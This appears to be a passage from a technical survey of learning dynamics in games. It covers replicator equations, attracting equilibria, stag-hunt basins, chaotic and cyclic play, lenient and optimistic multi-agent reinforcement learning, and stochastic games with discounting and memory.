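If action $i$ strictly dominates action $j$, always earning at least $c$ more, the ratio $x_j/x_i$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$. Action $j$ therefore dies out if the learner starts out using both. In the prisoner's dilemma $c$ is 1, so two players who start by cooperating 99 per cent of the time cooperate less than 1 per cent of the time within 9.2 units of time. Once a dominated action has faded, another may become dominated in the remaining game and die out too.

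The replicator equation eliminates strictly dominated actions, but *Inertial game dynamics and applications to constrained optimization* (2013) notes that it can fail to eliminate weakly dominated ones, which never earn more than some alternative and sometimes earn less. Suppose the first player's action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 1 if the second player chooses left and 0 if the second player chooses right. The second player always gains 1 by choosing left. If both players start with equal probabilities on their two actions, right disappears so quickly that the first player has little time to learn that action 2 is worse. The log-odds of action 1 rise by only $\ln 2$ in total, so the probability of action 2 falls toward one third instead of zero.

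Elimination also requires $f_i$ to be an expected payoff. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, model an agent that plans by simulating itself and an opponent. The agent scores action $i$ by $\sum_k a_{ik}\ln y_k$ instead of the usual expected payoff, $\sum_k a_{ik}y_k$. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation then outscores defection by $-2\ln y-\ln(1-y)$, which is always positive, so defection dies out. An equation can therefore have the replicator form and still favour the dominated action, although none of the learning rules derived so far produces such scores.

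### Which equilibria attract

A rest point attracts if players who start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) states what game theorists call the folk theorem. In every game, the points that attract under the replicator equation with one population per player are exactly the strict Nash equilibria. A weaker kind of stability requires only that players who start nearby stay nearby, and only Nash equilibria have it. The centre of matching pennies is stable in this weaker sense.

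Strict equilibria attract because, near a strict equilibrium, each player's equilibrium action earns more than any alternative, so the alternatives decay exponentially, just as dominated actions do. In *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved the converse, that only strict equilibria attract, for follow-the-regularised-leader with either the entropy or the squared penalty. The learning dynamics preserve volume in the space of the players' payoff totals. This property underlies recurrence in zero-sum games, but it holds in every game. A fully mixed equilibrium therefore cannot attract all nearby points, because the region around it would have to shrink. The proof for equilibria that mix only some of the actions is longer and assumes that every unused action earns strictly less than the used ones, which is true in almost all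 games.

In *Survival of the strictest*, Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021) extended the equivalence from the equation to algorithms with random feedback, including those in which players see only their own rewards. Under these algorithms, an equilibrium attracts play with arbitrarily high probability exactly when it is strict.

The one-population equation behaves differently. Suppose two players each earn 1 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. In a single population the gap is $1-2x$, so the shares converge to one half, a fully mixed equilibrium. With two separate learners the gaps are $1-2y$ and $1-2x$, and almost any difference between their starting policies grows until they play opposite actions. Applying the one-population equation to two agents would therefore wrongly predict permanent mixing.

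Exploration changes all three predictions. In the table, $\tau$ is the temperature and $c$ is the dominating action's smallest payoff advantage over the dominated one.

| | Replicator equation | Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly dominated action | dies out | survives, with long-run odds of at most $e^{-c/\tau}$ against the better action |
| Strict equilibrium | always attracts | a nearby rest point attracts if $\tau$ is low, but can vanish as $\tau$ rises |
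| Fully mixed equilibrium | never attracts | a nearby rest point can attract, as in matching pennies |

The last row changes because forgetting makes volumes shrink. Sato and Crutchfield calculate that, for two agents with $n$ actions each, volumes shrink at a rate of $n-1$ times the sum of the agents' forgetting rates.

These theorems describe what happens near a point, but guaranteeing that learners get near one requires a game with more structure. *Preference graphs* (2025) lists classes of games in which the replicator equation leads to pure equilibria, including potential games and dominance-solvable games, in which repeatedly eliminating dominated actions leaves one profile. In a potential game, when one player switches actions, a single function of everyone's actions changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff, so all the players are in effect trying to increase the same function.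 Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024), in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, prove that in almost all potential games the replicator equation and gradient ascent both converge to a Nash equilibrium from every start that gives all actions positive probability.

### The two basins of the stag hunt

The stag hunt is a potential game with two strict equilibria, so the theorems narrow the outcome to these two. The starting policies determine which one the learners reach, so predicting it requires knowing the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

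Let $x$ and $y$ be the players' probabilities of hunting stag. The replicator equation gives $\dot x = x(1-x)(3y-2)$ and $\dot y = y(1-y)(3x-2)$. Dividing one by the other and separating the variables gives

$$\frac{3x-2}{x(1-x)}\,dx = \frac{3y-2}{y(1-y)}\,dy .$$

The left side is the differential of $-\ln[x^2(1-x)]$ and the right side that of $-\ln[y^2(1-y)]$, so the ratio of $x^2(1-x)$ to $y^2(1-y)$ keeps its value along every path. Players who start exactly on the boundary converge to the mixed equilibrium at $x=y=\tfrac23$, where the ratio is 1. Setting the two expressions equal and factorising gives

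$$(x-y)\,(x+y-x^2-xy-y^2)=0 .$$

The first factor is the diagonal, along which policies move away from the mixed equilibrium. The second is the boundary:

$$x^2+xy+y^2=x+y .$$

This curve runs from the corner where only one player hunts stag, through the mixed equilibrium, to the opposite corner. Solving for $y$ and integrating gives the area below it, from which the players end up hunting hare:

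$$\int_0^1 \tfrac12\Big(1-x+\sqrt{1+2x-3x^2}\Big)dx=\frac{9+2\sqrt3\,\pi}{27}\approx 0.736 .$$

If the starting policies are drawn uniformly from the square, the players therefore have about a 26 per cent chance of ending up hunting stag. Panageas and Piliouras (2014) obtained this number in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* for a stag hunt with payoffs of 5, 0, 4 and 2, which has the same payoff gaps.

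Plain gradient ascent drops the factors $x(1-x)$ and $y(1-y)$, leaving $\dot x=3y-2$ and $\dot y=3x-2$. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(x+y-\tfrac43\big)=3\big(x+y-\tfrac43\big),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}(x-y)=-3(x-y).$$

The difference between $x$ and $y$ shrinks to zero, while their sum moves away from $\tfrac43$ on whichever side it started. The boundary between the basins is therefore the straight line $x+y=\tfrac43$. The edges of the square don't affect this boundary, because a player near an edge moves inwards until both players are moving in the same direction. The stag basin is a right triangle with legs of length $\tfrac23$, so its area is $\tfrac29$.

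| Rule | Boundary | Share of starts that end in stag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on probabilities | $x+y=\tfrac43$ | 22% |
| Replicator equation | $x^2+xy+y^2=x+y$ | 26% |
| Softmax policy gradient | no simple formula | 30%, by numerical integration |

The same Nash equilibria are rest points under all three rules, and the same two of these equilibria are attractors. The rules differ in how often they reach each attractor. In this game, the rules that slow down near certainty reach the stag equilibrium more often.

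This advantage depends on the game. Sakos and colleagues prove that, in symmetric two-action coordination games, gradient ascent reaches the better equilibrium more often than the replicator equation exactly when that equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Raising both stag payoffs by 1 makes stag risk-dominant, and the shares become 78 per cent for gradient ascent and 74 per cent for the replicator equation. In their simulations, gradient ascent also did better in larger games where players received a payoff only for choosing the same action. With 20 actions, the ratio of the best possible total payoff to the average total the learners reached averaged 1.11 for gradient ascent and 1.21 for the replicator equation.

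Other learning rules can differ much more. *Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) cites a family of three-action games, constructed by Golman and Page, in which the overlap between an equilibrium's basin under the replicator equation and its basin under best-response learning becomes vanishingly small. Castro proves that the overlap cannot vanish if the game also has an unstable, fully mixed equilibrium and a further condition on the paths holds.

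The uniform distribution of starting points is a convention that few real learners match. Nearly all agents that start close to even odds end up hunting hare under each of the three rules in the table. A forecast for a particular system should use the distribution of policies that its initialisation produces.

### Cycles and chaos

Many games have no strict equilibrium, and learners playing them may never settle. Rock-paper-scissors shows most of the possibilities. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a tie scores $\epsilon_1$ for the first player and $\epsilon_2$ for the second. The game is zero-sum if $\epsilon_1=-\epsilon_2$. In 2002 Sato, Akiyama and Farmer studied this game under the two-population replicator equation. When ties score 0 for both players, the policies wind regularly around the equilibrium. When ties score 0.5 for the first player and −0.5 for the second, the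 starting policies determine whether the motion is regular or chaotic. In an example from Sato and Crutchfield, the second player starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The motion is then regular if the first player starts near 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, but chaotic if the first player starts at 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60.

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting point grow exponentially. If they grow like $e^{\lambda t}$, measuring the starting policies ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only $2.3/\lambda$ units of time. In the zero-sum game, the players' average policies still approach the Nash equilibrium.

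Agents that forget don't always settle at an equilibrium. With a forgetting rate of 0.01 and $\epsilon_1=0.5$, Sato and Crutchfield found a stable limit cycle, a repeating loop that attracts nearby paths, at $\epsilon_2=0.025$, and chaotic attractors at $\epsilon_2=-0.365$. For other values close to the zero-sum case, the agents could reach the equilibrium. Low regret doesn't guarantee convergence either. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that chaos can occur in very small games even when the players achieve the best possible rate for swap regret, a stricter measure that compares each action with its best replacement.

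In 2013 Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer studied how common such behaviour is beyond rock-paper-scissors. They simulated players who gradually forget, using two-player games with many actions and random payoffs. The outcome depended on the speed of forgetting relative to the strength of the response to payoffs, which acts as a temperature, and on the correlation between the players' payoffs, which ranges from −1 for zero-sum games to 1 for identical interests. At high temperatures, learning converged to a single rest point. At low temperatures, positively correlated payoffs produced a large number of stable rest points, while negatively correlated ones often led to cycles or high-dimensional chaos. Sanders, Farmer and Galla later extended the analysis to more players and found that the range of parameters with a stable rest point shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

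Cycles are easier to predict than chaos, and Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, give a test for which ones are stable. It starts from the game's preference graph, which has a node for every combination of pure actions and an arrow wherever one player gains by switching. The test then takes three steps:

1. Choose a closed route along the arrows, and suppose that each player always plays the action with the highest payoff total so far. At each stop the totals grow at constant rates, so a simple formula gives the time until another action catches up and the player switches.
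2. Write the effect of each stop on the totals as a matrix, and multiply the matrices around the route.
3. Find the eigenvalue of the product with the largest magnitude. The cycle is stable if this eigenvalue is a real number above 1, no other matches its size, and totals in the proportions of its eigenvector spend a positive time at every stop.

Players who always choose the action with the highest total payoff so far are using best-response dynamics, a continuous form of fictitious play. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under these dynamics exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation. After long play, the differences between total payoffs become so large that a softmax over them picks the leading action almost all the time.

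In one version of Shapley's game, for example, the first player earns 1 by matching the second, the second earns 1 by playing one action ahead of the first (2 against 1, 3 against 2, 1 against 3), and all other payoffs are zero. The only Nash equilibrium is uniform play. The cycle has six stops, and each stop eventually lasts as long as the one just before it plus the one three before it. Each stop is then about 1.47 times as long as the last, and each lap is about 9.9 times as long as the last. This ratio between laps is the eigenvalue. Exactly one player earns 1 at any moment on the cycle, so their combined payoff is 1, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium.

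In matching pennies, the same calculation gives a largest eigenvalue of 1. The cycle of four stops continues indefinitely but doesn't attract, which fits the closed loops of the replicator equation. Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove that a longer cycle is always stable if no arrow leaves it, so in such games an analyst can establish stability from which switches each player prefers, without knowing by how much.

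The test checks only one route at a time, and routes can revisit stops and grow very long. It also can't detect chaos. When a Q-learner explores, its log-odds are bounded, so the stops can't keep getting longer.

### From predicted behaviour to dispositions

Each of these predictions gives the probabilities with which an agent chooses among listed actions in one game, or how those probabilities change, given the payoffs, the starting policies and the other players' learning rules. These probabilities describe a disposition only in a narrow sense, and they can change quickly. Suppose an agent has learned to hunt stag 99 per cent of the time and its partner switches permanently to hare. Under the replicator equation, the agent's log-odds of hunting stag fall by 2 per unit of time, so it reaches even odds after 2.3 units. Its earlier record of stag hunting affects this time only through the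 probability it had reached.

Different games can produce the same path of learning, and Piliouras and colleagues point out that an observer can't tell from the behaviour which of these games is being played. The path therefore doesn't reveal the agents' motives. For example, adding 4 to each player's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the other player defects doesn't change how much a player's own choice affects its payoff. The equations stay the same, and both players learn to defect at the same speed as before. But mutual defection now gives each player 5, while mutual cooperation gives each 3. Defecting, which harms the other player in the original game, now usually helps it. An observer who saw only the two policies converge to defection could not tell whether the agents were exploiting or helping each other.

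A mixed equilibrium contains even less information about the players' incentives. Choosing each action with equal probability is an equilibrium of matching pennies, where the players' interests conflict, and also of a coordination game where both players win by matching. After a small disturbance, the policies circle the equilibrium in matching pennies but move away from it in the coordination game, so an analyst can learn more about incentives from the response to a disturbance than from the equilibrium itself.

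The equation also does not predict what an agent will do in a different game. A Cross learner trained on the stag hunt stores one probability per action, and those probabilities have no meaning in a game with other actions. If the actions keep their names but the payoffs change, the old policy is only a starting point, and the new payoffs determine how it changes.

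## Lenient learning in cooperative games

Ordinary learners in the stag hunt usually end up hunting hare, although they would each earn more if they both hunted stag. The same thing can happen in fully cooperative games, where every player receives the same reward. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, attribute the problem to relative overgeneralization, a term they credit to Wiegand. Agents prefer an action that does tolerably well with many partner actions over one that does best with the right partner action. Lenient learning addresses this by having an agent ignore low rewards that may be due to its partner's mistakes.

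### The climbing game

The standard example comes from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Each cell gives the reward both players receive.

| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| First plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| First plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The players do best when both choose action 1. But early in learning, each faces a partner who chooses almost at random. Against such a partner, the first player earns an average of −6.3 from action 1, −5.7 from action 2 and 1.7 from action 3, while the second player earns −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both therefore drift towards action 3, which earns them 5 each when they both play it.

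From there, the first player does better by switching to action 2 while the second still plays action 3, which raises the reward to 6. The second player then also switches to action 2, which raises it to 7. Claus and Boutilier observed this climb in Q-learners with Boltzmann exploration and a falling temperature. The climb stops at 7 because a player who tries action 1 alone now receives −30.

Agents that could see their partner's actions did not do much better in these experiments. They learned the value of each joint action, but still chose their own actions by averaging over what the partner usually did. Claus and Boutilier proposed more optimistic ways for these agents to choose actions, but thought little could be done for independent learners, which see only their own rewards.

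With a shared reward, both players can be misled in this way only if they have at least three actions. Suppose they have two, with rewards $a$ when both play action 1, $b$ when both play action 2, $p$ when only the first plays action 1 and $q$ when only the second does. Both prefer action 2 against a random partner only if $a+p<q+b$ and $a+q<p+b$. Adding these gives $a<b$, so they do better when both play action 2 than when both play action 1. This argument does not apply to the stag hunt because its rewards are not shared. When only one player hunts stag, that player earns 1 and the other earns 3.

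### Learning from the best of several rewards

A lenient agent collects $\kappa$ rewards for an action and learns only from the highest. Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, built this into the replicator equation by replacing each action's expected payoff with the expected value of the highest reward. If the partner's policy is $y$, the lenient payoff of action $i$ is

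$$u_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,y_j\;\frac{\Big(\sum_{k:\,a_{ik}\le a_{ij}}y_k\Big)^{\kappa}-\Big(\sum_{k:\,a_{ik}<a_{ij}}y_k\Big)^{\kappa}}{\sum_{k:\,a_{ik}=a_{ij}}y_k}.$$

The first power is the probability that none of the $\kappa$ rewards exceeds $a_{ij}$, and the second is the probability that all of them fall below it. Their difference is the probability that the highest reward is exactly $a_{ij}$. The denominator prevents double counting when several partner actions give the same reward. With $\kappa=1$ the formula reduces to the ordinary expected payoff $(Ay)_i$.

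For action 1 in the climbing game, a random partner and three samples, the highest reward is 11 unless all three samples miss it, which has probability $(2/3)^3=8/27$. It is −30 only if all three samples are −30, which has probability 1/27. The lenient payoff is therefore

$$u_1=\frac{19\cdot 11+7\cdot 0+1\cdot(-30)}{27}\approx 6.6 .$$

The other payoffs follow in the same way.

| Action | First player, one sample | First player, three samples | Second player, one sample | Second player, three samples |
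|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.3 | 6.6 | −6.3 | 6.6 |
| 2 | −5.7 | 5.4 | −7.7 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

Both players now value action 1 most. As each plays it more often, its lenient payoff rises for the other, so learners who start by choosing each action with equal probability reach the reward of 11. With only two samples, the first player would value actions 1 and 3 equally, at 2.8, and the second would still prefer action 3.

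### Larger basins

The lenient replicator equation is

$$\dot x_i=x_i\Big[u_i-\sum_j x_j u_j\Big].$$

Leniency changes how often learners reach each equilibrium, but if rewards depend only on the players' actions, it does not change the strict equilibria. Against a partner who always plays the same action, all $\kappa$ rewards are equal, so the highest is also the average. A strictly dominated action also remains dominated, so lenient players still defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

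In the stag hunt, hare always pays 3 and the lenient payoff of stag is $4-3(1-y)^\kappa$, so the payoff gap becomes

$$g=1-3(1-y)^\kappa .$$

A player moves towards stag when the partner's probability of hunting stag exceeds $1-3^{-1/\kappa}$. The equations still separate, as they did for ordinary learners, and integrating them numerically gives the size of the stag basin.

| Samples per update | Partner's probability of stag needed | Share of starts that end in stag |
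|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 26% |
| 2 | 42% | 58% |
| 3 | 31% | 73% |

In the stag hunt, the choice of learning rule matters much less than the level of lenience, since the three ordinary rules compared earlier all reached stag from 22 to 30 per cent of starting points. Panait and colleagues found the same in two benchmark coordination games when they modelled Q-learning and cooperative coevolution, in which separate populations each evolve one part of a joint solution.

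### Lenient Q-learning and mixed pairs

The model of lenient Q-learning replaces $(Ay)_i$ with $u_i$ in the Q-learning equation and leaves the entropy term unchanged. *Empirical and Theoretical Support for Lenient Learning* (Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls, 2011) found that plain lenient Q-learning deviated considerably from this equation, and that the size of the deviation depended on the initial Q-values. The paper therefore combined leniency with the frequency adjustment, which divides the step size by the action's probability. In the stag hunt, the resulting algorithm followed the equation closely for low, neutral and high initial values, and its basin of attraction for the stag outcome was larger than that of the non-lenient version.

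In the stag hunt, one lenient learner can be enough to bring an ordinary partner to the better outcome, as Bloembergen and colleagues show in their survey. In a calculation without exploration, both players start at even odds and only the second is lenient, with three samples. The ordinary player's gap is −0.5, so it starts moving towards hare. The lenient player's gap is $1-3/8=0.625$, so it moves towards stag. The ordinary player's probability of hunting stag falls to about 42 per cent, but by then the lenient player is hunting stag two thirds of the time, so the ordinary player starts moving back towards stag. Both end up hunting stag, whereas two ordinary learners with the same start would end up hunting hare.

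Leniency can also make an agent stubborn. In the battle of the sexes, both players want to agree but each prefers a different option. A player gets 1 for agreeing on its preferred option, 1/2 for agreeing on the other and 0 for disagreeing. An ordinary learner starts to give way when its partner chooses the partner's favourite more than 67 per cent of the time. For a lenient learner that takes three samples, the threshold is about 80 per cent. Accordingly, in the 2011 experiments, lenient learners facing ordinary ones had a larger basin of attraction for their own preferred outcome.

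The persuasion seen in the stag hunt does not carry over to the climbing game. Wei and Luke paired their lenient algorithm with an ordinary Q-learner and found the best joint action in only 27 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,999 when both agents were lenient. They left the Q-learner's settings at default values, which may have made the result worse, but the payoffs suggest a more basic reason. Once the Q-learner has settled on action 3, the lenient agent never receives more than 0 for action 1, so taking the highest of several rewards does not help.

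### The price of optimism

Lenient agents need more experience because an agent that learns from the best of three rewards updates only once for every three times it takes an action. If it takes an action with probability 0.01, it needs 300 rounds on average to collect three rewards for that action. The formula also assumes that the partner's policy barely changes while the agent collects these rewards.

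A more serious problem is that a high reward may come from luck. Wei and Luke tested a version of the climbing game in which every reward is random but has the same average as in the original game. When both players choose action 1, they receive 10 or 12 with equal probability, and when both choose action 2, they receive 14 or 0 with equal probability. If an agent keeps only the highest of three rewards, its estimates average 11.75 for the first pair and 12.25 for the second, although the true averages are 11 and 7. This error remains when the partner stops exploring, because the noise comes from the game itself.

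Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, softens the optimism instead of discarding low rewards. It uses the step size $\alpha$ when a reward exceeds the current estimate and a smaller step size $\beta$ when it falls short. Setting $\beta=\alpha$ gives ordinary Q-learning, and $\beta=0$ ignores every disappointment. For small steps and a fixed partner, the estimate for stag settles where the upward and downward pulls balance:

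$$\alpha\,y\,(4-Q)=\beta\,(1-y)\,(Q-1).$$

Stag is then worth more than 3 if $y>2\beta/(\alpha+2\beta)$. If $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, the partner has to hunt stag only 17 per cent of the time, about the same threshold as for a lenient learner with six samples. But the bias is permanent, so this learner would also overvalue the 14-or-0 pair, valuing it at 12.7 and the better pair at 11.8.

Wei and Luke's solution is to reduce leniency over time. Each action has its own temperature $T$, which starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 per cent each time the agent takes the action. The agent ignores a reward below its current estimate with probability $e^{-1/(\theta T)}$, where $\theta$ controls how long leniency lasts. With $\theta=1$, it ignores 98 per cent of such rewards at first and 37 per cent after it has taken the action about 780 times. Eventually it learns from averages again, but by then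 its partner no longer chooses at random.

They compared this algorithm with others over 10,000 runs per game, tuning each algorithm to each game. Distributed Q-learning, the most optimistic of them, immediately raises an estimate to match any higher reward and never lowers it. The table gives the share of runs in which each algorithm found the best joint action.

| Algorithm | No noise | Noise only when both play action 2 | Noise everywhere |
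|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 28% | 39% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 75% | 26% |
| Fading leniency | 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Constant optimism is enough when the partner's behavior is the only source of variation, but when the rewards themselves are noisy, reducing optimism over time makes a large difference.

Optimistic learners are also sensitive to their initial estimates. If an estimate starts above every reward its action can bring, a lenient agent ignores all the rewards that would lower it. In the climbing game, the fading algorithm's success rate dropped quickly when the initial values exceeded 10.

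Games with several equally good outcomes cause a further delay. Claus and Boutilier's penalty game pays 10 if both players choose action 1 or both choose action 3, a penalty $k$ if one chooses 1 and the other 3, 2 if both choose action 2, and 0 otherwise. Against a random partner, an ordinary learner prefers action 2 if $k$ is below −8, whereas a lenient learner with three samples does so only if $k$ is below −152. But actions 1 and 3 look equally good, and the players still have to agree on one. In one of Wei and Luke's runs with extreme leniency, both agents valued the two actions at nearly 10 until about round 6,500, when one agent settled on action 1. The other did the same about 250 rounds later.

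### Optimism in deep networks

In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the values and trains on replayed experiences. When several agents learn at once, these experiences go out of date, so a low stored reward may reflect a mistake that the partner no longer makes. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues, 2017) brought leniency to this setting by giving each state-action pair its own decaying temperature, much like the fading schedule above.

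Later methods filter experience or change the structure of the value estimates. One method discards whole episodes whose total reward falls outside a gradually expanding interval. *CURO* (2022), which proposes a training curriculum to overcome relative overgeneralization, argues that this method may not converge and scales poorly to large tasks. It also reports that WQMIX and QPLEX, two deep methods that learn values for a whole team, overcome relative overgeneralization to some extent but can still fail when it is strong.

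Policy gradients allow a simpler form of optimism. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) sets negative advantages to zero, so that agents learn only from outcomes that were better than expected. In the stag hunt, when each player is equally likely to choose stag or hare, the average reward is 2.75. Hunting stag exceeds this by 1.25 half the time, and hunting hare always exceeds it by 0.25. With negative advantages set to zero, the average advantage is therefore 0.625 for stag and 0.25 for hare. The method outperformed strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks, including simulated robots and a cooperative cooking game, and matched them on the rest.

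Clipping does not remove the problem in every game, however. In the climbing game with random play, the penalties lower the average reward to −3.4, so even a reward of 0 is above average. If the agents measure advantages against that average, learning initially pushes the first player most strongly towards action 2 and the second player most strongly towards action 3.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies optimism to the next state instead of the reward. Its MaxMax Q-learning algorithm samples several states that might follow an action and learns from the one with the highest estimated value. This approximates what would happen if the other agents acted well.

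*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such methods introduce optimism through ad hoc devices, such as unequal learning rates or altered returns, and looks for a common basis in the theory of risk-sensitive decisions. The lenient payoff is already risk-seeking. If the partner hunts stag with probability $y$, an agent with $\kappa$ samples values stag as if that probability were $1-(1-y)^\kappa$, so with three samples it treats a 50 per cent chance as 87.5 per cent. The same agent would also choose a coin flip between rewards of 0 and 1 over a certain reward of 0.8. This preference for risk is useful while bad outcomes come from a partner who is still learning, but it reduces the agent's reward when they come from chance.

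## Games with states and memory

In every game so far, the payoff table was the same in each round and an action affected only the current reward. In many real situations, payoffs change over time and actions have later effects. For example, a firm that cuts its price today may change what its rival charges tomorrow. A stochastic game models such situations with a set of states, each with its own payoff table. The current state and the players' actions determine the probability of each next state. A policy now gives the probability of each action in each state. A repeated matrix game is a stochastic game with one state.

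### One replicator system per state

The first models of this kind described networks of learning automata, in which each agent has one automaton per state. After choosing an action, an automaton waits until the game returns to its state, then updates on the average reward the agent received in the meantime. Vrancx, Tuyls and Westra (2008), in *Switching Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, modelled these agents by dividing the space of policies into cells, each with its own fixed replicator equation. The model switched equations when the policies crossed into another cell. Bloembergen and colleagues criticise this piecewise approach because the payoffs change with the policies even within a cell, and because the switches produce sudden jumps that the paths of actual learners do not show.

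In 2009 Daniel Hennes, Karl Tuyls and Matthias Rauterberg replaced the cells with a single system, the state-coupled replicator equation. For one agent it reads

$$\dot x_i(s) = x_i(s)\,\chi_s\Big[F_i(s)-\sum_k x_k(s)\,F_k(s)\Big],$$

where $x_i(s)$ is the probability of action $i$ in state $s$ and $\chi_s$ is the share of rounds that the game spends in $s$ under the current policies. The fitness $F_i(s)$ is a long-run average reward. To calculate it, suppose the players always choose a particular combination of actions $a$ in state $s$ and follow their current policies elsewhere. Their average reward is then

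$$\bar r(s,a)=\chi_s\,r(s,a)+\sum_{s'\neq s}\chi_{s'}\,f(s'),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $f(s')$ is the expected reward in state $s'$, and the shares $\chi$ are those that result from playing $a$ in $s$. Averaging over the other players' actions gives $F_i(s)$. An action can therefore have high fitness despite a poor immediate reward if it leads to better states.

Learning is slow in rarely visited states because the automaton seldom updates and its action accounts for only a small part of the average reward it learns from. The equation assumes that the game can always return to every state, since otherwise the long-run share of time spent in each state could depend on where the game started.

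As in matrix games, these learners can cycle. In a two-state version of matching pennies, the policies circle the equilibrium, but adding the entropy term from Q-learning to both the equation and the algorithm makes them converge.

### Future rewards as fitness

Most reinforcement learning uses discounted rewards instead of long-run averages. A reward $k$ rounds ahead counts $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Temporal-difference methods learn the expected sum of these discounted rewards by adjusting each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

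Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, derived equations for three of these methods by letting the batch of experience between updates grow without limit. The policy in each state then changes by

$$x_i(s)\leftarrow \frac{x_i(s)\,e^{\alpha\,\phi_i(s)/\tau}}{\sum_k x_k(s)\,e^{\alpha\,\phi_k(s)/\tau}},$$

which is Hedge's formula with a new fitness $\phi$ in place of the payoff. For actor-critic learning, which stores a policy and a separate estimate of each state's value,

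$$\phi_i(s)=(1-\gamma)\,R_i(s)+\gamma\,V_i^{\text{next}}(s).$$

Here $R_i(s)$ is the expected immediate reward and $V_i^{\text{next}}(s)$ is the expected value of the next state. SARSA, which learns from the action it takes next, subtracts $\tau\ln x_i(s)$, which pulls its policy towards randomness. Q-learning subtracts the same term but values the next state by its best action. The visiting share $\chi_s$ no longer appears, because an unlimited batch contains enough experience of every state.

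A two-state game shows how the discount factor $\gamma$ affects cooperation. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5 in the good state but only 2 in the bad one. The next round is in the good state if both players cooperate and in the bad state otherwise. Against a partner who always cooperates, a single defection gains 1 now and loses 3 in the next round, so cooperation is the better choice if $3\gamma>1$. This agrees with the general condition in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) that $\gamma$ must exceed the payoff a cooperator gives up divided by the difference between the two benefits.

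That condition makes cooperation stable, but learners must still get there. Suppose the players cooperate with probabilities $x$ and $y$, each the same in both states. The good state is then worth $3y$ more to the first player than the bad one, and cooperating raises the chance of reaching it from 0 to $y$. The first player's payoff gap is therefore $3\gamma y^2-1$. In the continuous-time equation that Geng and colleagues use for actor-critic learners, this gives, apart from a constant speed,

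$$\dot x=x(1-x)\,(3\gamma y^2-1).$$

With a high enough discount factor, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Two players who start with the same policy learn to cooperate only when they start above a threshold of $1/\sqrt{3\gamma}$.

| Discount factor | Starting probability of cooperation needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | never enough |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 0.7 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 61% |
| 0.99 | 58% |

Players who start at even odds learn to defect at every discount factor, even though cooperation is stable whenever the discount factor is above one third.

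Barfuss and colleagues found a similar dependence in a different two-state prisoner's dilemma. SARSA learners that started out equally likely to cooperate or defect learned to cooperate if the discount factor was high enough, but never when they played either state's game on its own.

In another of their games, the players do best by taking turns exploiting each other, which earns each an average of 5 per round. Learners with high enough discount factors learned to take turns when their starting probabilities were 0.51 and 0.49, but not when all were exactly 0.5. Under the deterministic equations, identical learners stay identical, so they can never take different roles, though sampling noise would make real agents diverge.

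In the turn-taking game, Q-learners and SARSA learners also cooperated less as the discount factor approached 1. A likely reason is that the fitness includes the factor $1-\gamma$, which shrinks the differences between actions while the pull towards randomness stays the same. In the worked example, a SARSA learner at temperature 0.2 with a fully cooperative partner would cooperate 70 per cent of the time at $\gamma=0.9$, but only 52 per cent at $\gamma=0.99$. If rewards are scaled this way, raising the discount factor requires lowering the temperature.

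### Memory as state

The same equations apply to agents that remember. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the previous round can serve as the state, as in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021). There are four states, one for each pair of actions, and 16 strategies without randomness. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, list the three that can form an equilibrium when both players use them:

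- **Always defect** is an equilibrium at every discount factor.
- **Grim trigger** cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round.
- **Win-stay, lose-shift** cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round, and defects otherwise.

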